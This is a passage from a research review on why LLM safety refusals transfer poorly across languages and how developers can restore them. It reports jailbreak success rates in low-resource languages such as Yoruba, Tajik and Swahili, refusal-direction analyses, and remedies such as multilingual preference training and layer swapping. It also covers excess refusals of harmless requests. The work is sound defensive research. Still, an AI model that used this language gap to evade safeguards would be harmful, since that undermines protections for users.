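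The strength of the tuning could also change the direction of the effect. Llama-3.2-1B complied slightly more often in Hindi after Hindi tuning with gentle settings, but much less often after tuning with standard ones. Small differences in a developer's settings may therefore matter as much as the choice of language, and a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

At least among the small models, the effect was somewhat weaker in the larger ones. The team also ran a limited test on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using gentle tuning settings and only English and Hindi data. The Qwen models again complied less after tuning, and the Llama model again complied more in English. But English tuning raised Llama's compliance in English more than Hindi tuning did, the reverse of the result for the 1-billion-parameter version.

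### From 1,000 examples to continued pretraining

Most national-language projects train on far more text than this. If each of the 1,000 examples had about 300 tokens, the dataset would total 300,000 tokens, while the ThaiLLM project used 64 billion, over 200,000 times as many. The type of data differs too. Example answers show a model responding helpfully to one request after another, which might weaken refusals directly. Continued pretraining uses ordinary text with no requests to refuse or fulfil, but it can change the weights much more.

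*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that process. The researchers started with finished OLMo 2 assistants with 7 and 13 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. They then ran a suite of safety tests in English. The table gives averages over the five languages, and higher scores are better.

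| | Safety, 7B | Safety, 13B | Following instructions, 7B | Following instructions, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 85.1 | 82.1 | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| All weights trained | 79.7 | 73.7 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| Important weights frozen | 85.0 | 80.5 | 66.9 | 73.0 |

Ordinary continued pretraining lowered the safety score by 6% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, increasing the shortfall from a perfect score by 36% and 47%, respectively. The models lost far more of their ability to follow instructions. The measured safety loss may be an underestimate, since a model that answers English requests partly in Igbo could pass a safety test by being hard to understand. The team found such mixing in 6.4% and 16.9% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models trained with two methods that update only part of the weights.

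The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, which runs 500 English examples through the assistant before adaptation. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it, adds up the scores for each column of a matrix, and freezes the highest-scoring half of the columns. The models learned the new languages about as well as with ordinary training, so adaptation did not have to reduce safety in English.

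Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test safety in the five target languages, where Hawkins and colleagues found some of their largest changes. They also used only 200 million tokens, less than a three-hundredth of what ThaiLLM used. When they trained the smaller model on only 20 million tokens of Igbo, its safety score fell just 1.6 points, to 83.5. Training on billions of tokens might therefore do more damage, although the English text that many developers mix in could offset some of it.

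The same group had tested safety in target languages a year earlier. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) adapted Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 assistants to seven languages, including Burmese and Tamil, and then merged each adapted model with its original. The merged models consistently outperformed the originals on translated safety tests. But these tests covered truthfulness and toxic or hateful language, not refusals, and a model can improve on them just by understanding the language better.

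In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of mostly Traditional Chinese text, then scored the toxicity of the models' Chinese answers from 0 to 1. The assistant version of Llama 2 averaged 0.11 after this training. The base model averaged 0.16 after the same training, and 0.07 after the team added Meta's post-training to it by weight arithmetic. Adding post-training after the Chinese text therefore produced less toxic answers than training an assistant directly on that text, which fits the idea that continued pretraining weakens the effects of post-training. However, the comparison lacks a score for the original assistant, and toxicity is again only a rough substitute for refusals.

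Finished national models allow a more direct but less controlled comparison of vulnerability. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that Typhoon-Llama3-8B and Nordic-Llama3-8B were more vulnerable than their parent, Llama3-8B. As with PLLuM's instruct versions, the gap may come from safety training that the new models never had. To measure the loss itself, a developer would have to continue pretraining a finished assistant on billions of tokens, then compare how often it refuses in the target language, and how often it answers harmless requests, before and after.

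## Why refusals learned in English carry over only in part

Hawkins and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model refuses depends partly on the language of the request. There are four main explanations for why refusals weaken outside English, and several may be true of the same model:

- The model understands the request less well and misses what makes it harmful.
- It understands the request but doesn't connect it with refusing.
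- Its safety training never covered the language.
- Particular requests are harder to refuse in particular languages, because of a bad translation or a cultural difference.

Poor understanding clearly matters in languages with very little text. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that models that refused up to 69% of English prompts refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, because they failed to understand the prompts. This also limited the attack success rate (ASR), since many answers were useless. In *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, switching from English mainly increased deflection (answers that neither refuse nor help), while ASR rose for some models and fell for others.

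A high refusal rate can mislead too. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, found that refusal rates reached their maximum immediately. These rates could not show whether a model had learned to refuse or its Hausa was too weak for it to comply.

But poor understanding can't explain every failure. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate was 23 points higher in Yoruba than in English, and a model has to understand a request at least roughly to give a harmful answer.

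Gaps in safety training are an obvious possible cause, but this is hard to test because developers rarely disclose which languages they covered. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, suggests that refusals get stronger as a language's share of the safety training data grows. Its results fit this pattern, with stronger refusals in Igbo and Hausa than in Igala, which has hardly any datasets. However, languages that are scarce in safety data are usually scarce in pretraining data too, so the same order would be expected if models simply understood Igala less well.

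### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe one.

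The team used MultiJail, a test set from Deng and colleagues' 2023 paper with 315 prompts in each of ten languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million answers in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

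The probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the difficulty it faces.

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | The model's robustness in English |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) the model is in this language |
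| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | Language | Difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. The next table gives an example with one model and two prompts. It uses the fit's average values for α (2.72), θ (0.92, although an appendix gives 1.30) and δ outside English (−0.26). The difficult prompt has a τ of 0.46, the median size. The values for β (0) and γ (−0.30) are invented, but γ is negative because the published results imply that prompts were generally slightly easier to answer safely in languages other than English.

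| | θ + δ | β + γ + τ | Difference × α | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either prompt in English | 0.92 | 0 | 2.50 | 92.4% |
| Ordinary prompt in the other language | 0.66 | −0.30 | 2.61 | 93.2% |
| Difficult prompt in the other language | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.36 | 79.6% |

The model is about as safe on the ordinary prompt as it is in English, but on the difficult prompt its share of unsafe answers rises from 7.6% to 20.4%. An average over many prompts could hide this increase.

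The equation can't separate all of these terms by itself. For example, adding 0.2 to γ for Swahili and 0.2 to every model's δ in Swahili leaves every prediction unchanged. Also, if a language made every prompt harder, that could show up as either a high γ or many high values of τ. To deal with the second problem, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small.

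The results depend partly on these choices. When the team used other reference languages, the ranking of models stayed similar, but two lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ shared only about 55 prompts on average.

The terms also show where a failure occurs more clearly than they show its cause. A negative δ in Swahili could mean that the model understands the language poorly or that its developer never gave it safety training in Swahili.

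### What the fit found about the causes

In 22 of the 61 configurations, models gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language tested. These 22 came from only six of the 16 models and included every configuration of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poor understanding of the language could explain Grok's unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They had another model look for answers that showed Grok had failed to understand the language, and it found them in about 2% of cases. Excluding those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. However, the check accepted any answer that engaged with the content, so it would have missed a fluent reply to a misread question.

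For most prompts, changing the language added no difficulty. Excluding the anchors, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, often giving both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered a lot for a few prompts. In Bengali, for example, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one. This prompt had the highest τ in several languages. Explaining how to warm a car isn't a safety failure, so an extreme τ can result from an error in the test.

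Some well-translated prompts also had a high τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions that readers elsewhere might not know, and others sounded less threatening in translation. The team considers culture a plausible contributor, but the evidence is thin because the speakers did not examine low-τ prompts for comparison, and those might have contained just as many American references.

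High values of τ were more common for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about discrimination. But language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was specific to individual prompts.

This makes τ hard to predict for a new language. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, the full equation ranked a safe outcome above an unsafe one in about 94% of pairs, compared with 89% without τ. When they hid an entire language, both versions did so in about 88% of pairs. The estimates for the models and prompts could still be used, but nobody can estimate which prompts are unusually hard in a language without testing them in that language.

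### A refusal direction in several languages

Researchers have also looked for the causes inside models. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a "refusal direction" for each of 14 languages. This is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the same measure as Hawkins and colleagues' "safety direction", and they calculated it from 128 prompts of each kind per language.

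They compared languages by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of a and b as vectors. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages. When the team strengthened the English direction inside Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model's compliance with harmful requests fell to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell from 58% to 28%.

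A shared direction doesn't guarantee that every harmful prompt activates it. Wang and colleagues also measured how well each model separated harmful from harmless prompts, using the silhouette score. This compares a prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

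| | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests complied with | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 82.9% |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed outside English because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages. This explanation fits the gap between English and the other languages, and the harmful prompts that bypassed refusal lay between the harmless and harmful groups. But Yoruba had better separation than German and far more compliance with harmful prompts, so the separation score is a poor predictor of safety in a particular language.

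Two languages could have parallel refusal directions even if the model refuses much less often in one of them. Before calculating each direction, the team removed harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, so the directions describe what refusal looks like when the model leans towards it.

Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. The last row shows compliance after she strengthened the English refusal direction.

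| | English | Belarusian | Yoruba | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests complied with | 4.9% | 24.7% | 61.5% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Silhouette score | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Complied with after strengthening | – | 1% | – | 41% | 43% |

Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. Directions measured in English or Belarusian influenced refusals in other languages, while those measured in Bashkir or Tajik had little effect even in their own language. Ivanova concludes that how universal the refusal direction is depends on how safe the model already is in a language.

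Belarusian may have benefited from its similarity to Russian, which is much better resourced. The Bashkir and Tajik results are more surprising because the model complied with nearly every harmful request in these languages, yet strengthening the English direction cut compliance by more than half. The model was able to refuse Tajik prompts, but rarely did so without this intervention. Strengthening the direction enough might also make the model refuse harmless requests.

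### Shared safety pathways

A single direction summarizes the state of a whole layer. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked at smaller parts, called neurons, and the connections between them. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in English and nine other languages.

For each language, the team used 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts paired with normal answers. They then mapped the connections in three steps:

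1. They scored how much each neuron contributed to the refusals and to the normal answers. In each layer they kept the neurons that ranked highly for refusals but not for normal answers.
2. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful prompts, and more so than on ordinary ones. They also linked them if changing one clearly changed the other.
3. They compared the resulting network, or safety pathway, with the English one. The connections that appeared in both made up the shared pathway.

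Languages that shared more of their pathway with English had lower ASRs to begin with. In a controlled test, disrupting the shared connections weakened refusals much more than disrupting the same number of random ones, so the shared connections seem to contribute to refusals. The link between overlap and safety is less certain, because it is based on nine languages and because languages with more training data might have both a larger overlap and better refusals.

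Miao and colleagues argue that models often understand a harmful request without passing it on to the pathway that produces refusals. Their example is a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly in one language but gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request in the same language. This shows that the model had some comprehension of the language, but a model can answer a simple question correctly and still miss the intent of another request.

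Their results also support Zhang and colleagues' view that attack success depends on the prompts as well as the language. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher attack success rate in Swahili than in Korean on one test (48.6% versus 19.2%), but a lower one on MultiJail (37.8% versus 52.4%).

### Literal and localized prompts in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cultural wording or the language itself causes the problem. The team translated an English safety test into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each harmful prompt as people in their community might phrase it, keeping the intent. The team compared the literal and localized versions on Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

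They calculated a refusal direction in each language from all the harmful prompts and a set of safe ones in the same language. They then measured how much of the English direction it retained:

retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

If hidden states had only two numbers, with an English direction of (4, 0) and a Swahili direction of (1, 3), the retained share would be 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The model would clearly distinguish harmful from safe Swahili prompts, but mostly along a different axis from the English one. A negative share means harmful prompts move the state away from the English refusal direction.

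The table gives percentages from layer 16 of each model, first for literal prompts and then for localized ones.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

All but one of the combinations retained less than 10%. Swahili in Llama retained about 27%, which shows that a language's connection to refusal can differ between models. The literal and localized versions had similar figures, so the loss was already present in the literal versions. However, the team measured both against the same safe prompts, which would make their directions look somewhat alike anyway.

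Local phrasing may still affect how models respond. *TukaBench* found that culturally grounded prompts produced more harmful answers and more deflections than direct translations from English did. A small change inside the model could be enough to change a borderline answer.

The internal measurements did not predict refusals well. Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would begin its response with a standard refusal phrase. It averaged about 1% for both kinds of prompt, which supports their conclusion that safety transfers badly. But Hausa had the highest probability, at 3.6% for literal prompts compared with 0.2% in each of the other languages, even though its retention was among the weakest. The measure also misses refusals that use unusual wording or an unexpected language.

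The results also don't rule out poor understanding by the models. Native speakers who read the models' answers found repetition, invented content and sudden switches of language. Amharic text was often corrupted, probably because the tokenizers split it into so many pieces. One Mistral model, however, gave a coherent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, which is a clearer sign that it understood the request and didn't refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and note that larger models might behave differently.

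### A shared mechanism that some languages trigger weakly

The four studies of models' internals measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether refusal is universal. Wang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, and Miao and colleagues supplied the refusals and analysed how the model produced them. Both therefore looked mainly at how refusal works once it begins. Oppong and colleagues included harmful prompts whether or not the model would refuse them, so their results also reflect how often refusal begins.

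A model can therefore have one refusal mechanism for many languages and still use it unreliably in some of them. In an invented example, harmful English prompts move the hidden state 10 units along the refusal direction on average, and the model refuses at 6 or above. It would usually refuse in a language where the average movement is 8, but rarely in one where it is 3. Ivanova's results for Tajik are consistent with this explanation.

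Any of the four explanations could weaken the signal. A model might misread the request, or read it correctly without having learned to refuse such requests in that language. The evidence for a partly shared mechanism is fairly strong, at least for well-resourced languages, but it is much less clear which cause matters most for a given model and language.

The wording of a request also matters. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) found that high-resource languages can be safer on plain requests but weaker under adversarial ones, though some models were exceptions.

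### When the target language becomes the strongest

None of these studies followed a finished assistant through adaptation to a new language, so applying their findings to a specialized model is mostly inference. Continued pretraining should reduce failures caused by poor understanding. If it also brings harmful requests in the target language closer to their English equivalents inside the model, refusals could improve without any new safety training. But the model might instead learn to write the language well without connecting it to refusal, which would raise its ASR.

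Limited evidence suggests that better skill in a language is not enough for refusals to carry over to it. Oppong and colleagues also examined AfriqueQwen, a Qwen model adapted to African languages. Native speakers found that it understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well, but its safety was inconsistent, and it often answered harmful requests directly, even in English. As with PLLuM's instruct versions, the cause may be missing safety training rather than the adaptation. A model built from a base model may lack a well-developed refusal mechanism for the target language to connect to.

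English may also stop being a sensible baseline. A model that works best in Thai could have weak refusals in English that nobody checks for. Grok's results show that a model's safest language isn't always one of its best-resourced, and among Silva and Westphall's specialized assistants, distance from the target language poorly predicted where refusals would fail. A model that becomes strongest in Thai therefore isn't necessarily safest in Thai. Its greater skill may also help it follow elaborate Thai jailbreaks that its parent model would have misunderstood.

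A developer could compare the parent's answers with the adapted model's to help separate these causes. If the parent's unusable answers mostly become refusals, its main problem was probably understanding the language. If they mostly become harmful answers, the adapted model can interpret the requests, but interpreting them doesn't reliably trigger refusal. The test should include prompts written by speakers of the language, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that tests in other languages won't reveal which prompts are unusually hard.

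## Ways to make safety training carry over

If a model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests in a particular language, developers can train it on refusals in that language, copy weights from a model that refuses well, train it to detect harm at a point where its internal representations of different languages are similar, or screen its traffic with a separate guard model. These methods need very different amounts of data, and researchers have tested most of them only on general-purpose assistants.

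### Refusal training in twelve languages

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse in the target language. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how many languages this training has to cover. They built RefusEU, a dataset with over 4,000 examples in each of 12 European languages. Each example contains a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer.

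Language models wrote the prompts directly in each language, covering 14 types of harm and ten styles of attack. The team kept a prompt only if two guard models both classified it as unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it that does not refuse wrote the harmful answers. The team audited 1,200 examples and found that every refusal was valid. A small team could copy this method without hiring many native speakers, but the prompts may miss harms that only local people would think of.

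The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one:

L = −ln σ(β · [ln(P(r) / P₀(r)) − ln(P(h) / P₀(h))])

Here r is the refusal and h is the harmful answer. P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β controls how far the model may drift. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula doesn't reward refusing in other languages, so any transfer has to come from what the languages share inside the model.

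The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models that other people had modified to remove refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after training on different sets of languages. The "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B: larger | 8B: smaller | 70B: larger | 70B: smaller |
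|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The results for the larger model support this. After English-only training, its ASR was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all twelve languages. For the smaller model, the researchers write that training in all twelve languages also gave the lowest ASR, but their table shows an average of 3.5%, compared with 2.5% after English-only training.

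The 2.5% figure looks better than it is, because English training often made the smaller model stop answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal still withholds the harmful answer, but it would be a poor result for an assistant that people choose for its Slovenian. The larger model almost always answered in the right language.

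The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data, since training in all twelve languages used 12 times as many examples as training in English alone. A fairer test would spread 2,889 examples over the twelve languages. The results may also vary from run to run. When the team trained the larger model on every language except English, its Polish ASR was 8.3% instead of 0.6%, even though the Polish examples were all still included. English may help Polish that much, but the difference could also be due to chance.

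The team also trained the smaller model on one language at a time and found that safety transferred better between related languages. Training in Portuguese left an ASR of 2.1% in Spanish, and training in Czech left 3.9% in Polish. But training in English left 0.4% in Spanish and 2.0% in Polish, although English is less closely related to them. Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related, yet training in Lithuanian left an ASR of 13.8% in Latvian, and training in Latvian left 18.0% in Lithuanian. A developer with no data in the target language should therefore probably start with English rather than a related language, at least for a Llama model.

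Refusal training reduced the models' general knowledge only slightly, with average scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, falling by about 0.3 points at most. The smaller model lost more of its fluency and grammatical correctness, especially in the smaller languages. Its answers in those languages were better written when a separate model translated the request into English and the answer back.

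The evaluation did not cover refusals of harmless requests, which is a serious omission because every preferred answer in the dataset is a refusal. Other evidence suggests that alignment can increase these refusals more in some languages than in others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned models with their unaligned versions on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 15% of the English prompts and 21% of the Vietnamese ones, while its unaligned version refused 1% of each. Llama 3.3 70B refused about as often as its unaligned version in English (7% against 8%) but more often in Arabic (11% against 4%). Developers who add refusal training should also include harmless requests with helpful answers, and measure excess refusals in the target language.

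### English-only and bilingual training for Italian

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, found that adding the target language to safety training doesn't always help. Most of the small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models they tested were less safe in Italian than in English. They then used supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, either in English only or in both languages.

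English training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally effective and needs no training, but it protects only users of services that include those instructions.

The difference from the RefusEU results may come from the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the answer it should give, while DPO also uses an answer to avoid. The starting models differed too. Wu and Brandao began with small assistants that already had some safety training, while the Llama models in the other study had lost their refusals and had much more room to improve. Neither study compared the two methods on the same model. The low ASRs of PLLuM's chat versions also support preference training, although that training was in Polish and included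 adversarial prompts.

### Swapping layers between models

A developer may have one model that is good at a language and another that is good at refusing harmful requests. If both were trained from the same assistant, their layers have the same shape, and the developer can build a new model with some layers from each. Shin and Hwang (2026) used this approach in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* to carry refusals from English to Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Their method handles each layer separately, whereas simple weight merging treats all layers alike.

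They trained the models for the experiment themselves, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B assistants. Each "language expert" trained on 70,000 to 80,000 general examples in one language. A single "safety expert" trained on 2,000 English safety examples. For each layer of each expert, they calculated how much training had changed the weights:

change = ‖W_expert − W_original‖ / ‖W_original‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a set of weights. They then divided each layer's change by the total for all layers of that expert, which gives the layer's share. If the safety expert's share exceeds the language expert's by more than 0.001, the new model takes the layer from the safety expert. If it is lower by more than 0.001, the layer comes from the language expert. Otherwise, the new model uses the average of the two. An invented example shows the three outcomes:

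| Layer | Safety expert's share | Language expert's share | Difference | Layer in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0280 | 0.0330 | −0.0050 | From the language expert |
| 15 | 0.0350 | 0.0300 | +0.0050 | From the safety expert |
| 22 | 0.0312 | 0.0308 | +0.0004 | Average of the two |

The rule assumes that the layers training changes most are the ones that matter most for the task. For Korean in Llama, safety training mainly changed the middle layers, while language training mainly changed the first and last ones, so the two experts combined well. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili, and in Qwen3. Shin and Hwang also applied the rule separately to the two main parts of each layer, with similar results.

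They tested the models on MultiJail. The table gives the percentage of answers that Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, classified as unsafe. "Trained on both" means that one model trained on the language and safety examples together.

| Model and language | Original | Language expert | Safety expert | Trained on both | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 35.9 | 11.8 |
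| Llama, Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama, Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama, Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3, Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3, Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 27.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3, Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 38.7 | 33.7 |

The problem and the remedy are both clearest in Korean. Training on general Korean examples made both assistants much less safe, as tuning on harmless data did to some of Hawkins and colleagues' models. Swapping layers more than reversed this loss of safety. But Korean accounts for about three quarters of Qwen3's average improvement over the language experts, and in Swahili, swapping made Qwen3 slightly worse.

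The Swahili figures are also the least reliable. Qwen3Guard's ratings matched human labels on all 50 Korean answers checked, but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. A second judge, based on Gemma 3, rated 55.9% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, nearly four times Qwen3Guard's figure. Because the two judges' results differ so much, a difference of a few percentage points in Swahili means very little.

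Swapping did little harm to the language experts' general ability. For Llama, the average mathematics score rose from 48.8 to 50.2 and the knowledge score from 35.3 to 36.0, while reading comprehension stayed about the same. However, the original Llama scored 51.5 in mathematics and 37.3 in knowledge, so the language experts were not much better at their languages than the model they started from. The safety expert, which had no extra language training, was also about as safe on average as the swapped models. In this experiment, a developer could have done nearly as well by adding English safety training to the original assistant without the language training.

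Swapping layers would be more useful for a national model that had gained a lot from its adaptation, but it might also be harder. After continued pretraining on billions of tokens, layers from the safety expert may no longer work well next to the adapted ones. Shin and Hwang did not test this, and they did not measure excess refusals.

### Training where languages look alike

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make refusal depend on a request's meaning, regardless of its language. In the models they examined, the first and last layers grouped requests mostly by language, while some middle layers grouped them mostly by meaning. They use the term "semantic bottleneck" for the layer where meaning dominates most.

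To find it, they gave a model the same requests in several languages and calculated two silhouette scores at each layer. One treats all requests in the same language as a group, and the other treats all translations of the same request as a group. The bottleneck is the layer with the largest gap:

gap = silhouette score by meaning − silhouette score by language

For example, if a layer scored 0.30 by meaning and 0.05 by language, its gap would be 0.25. The bottleneck was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 45% and 68% of the way through six Qwen models.

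The training then has two steps. First, the team freezes the model and trains a small extra network, the interpreter, to read the hidden state at the bottleneck and produce a number z. The higher z is, the more harmful the request appears. The loss is:

L₁ = −[s · ln σ(z) + (1 − s) · ln(1 − σ(z))]

Here, s is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If the interpreter gives a harmful request a 90% chance of being harmful, the loss is 0.11, compared with 2.30 if it gives a 10% chance.

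Next, the team trains the model itself to take the interpreter's finding into account. They used a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable and so doesn't need pairs:

L₂ = ω · σ(λ · [ln(P(y | x, z) / P₀(y | x, z)) − k])

P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to answer y, given request x and the interpreter's signal z. The reference point k reflects how far the model has moved from the original overall, and λ scales the result. Because ω is negative for desirable answers and positive for undesirable ones, reducing the loss makes desirable answers more likely. In practice, when the interpreter detects harm, the system adds a short instruction to refuse in the user's language. The method therefore resembles a guard model that reads the assistant's internal state.

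The team trained on English, Chinese and Korean and tested on ten languages. The table gives ASRs, in percent, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. ORPO is another preference-training method. Neither ORPO nor ordinary KTO uses the interpreter.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: all ten | Llama: Swahili | Llama: Bengali | Qwen2.5 7B: all ten | Qwen2.5: Swahili | Qwen2.5: Bengali |
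|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary KTO | 4.4 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 65.0 | 19.5 |
| ORPO | 4.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 50.5 | 13.0 |
| LASA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 10.5 |

Most of the fall from 24.7% to 2.8% on Llama came from more refusal training rather than the bottleneck, since ordinary KTO on the same three languages already reached 4.4%. The interpreter made its clearest difference in Swahili, especially for Qwen2.5, where ordinary training barely helped. Its position also mattered, as attaching it to Llama's last layer gave an average ASR of 8.0%, worse than ordinary KTO.

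The method can only work if the model understands the language. In the Qwen2.5 family, the interpreter recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately in models with higher Swahili knowledge scores, though the gains levelled off. This is encouraging for a specialized model, because its developer has already improved the model's understanding of the language. But continued pretraining could shift the bottleneck or weaken the grouping by meaning, so the developer would need to locate the bottleneck again after adaptation.

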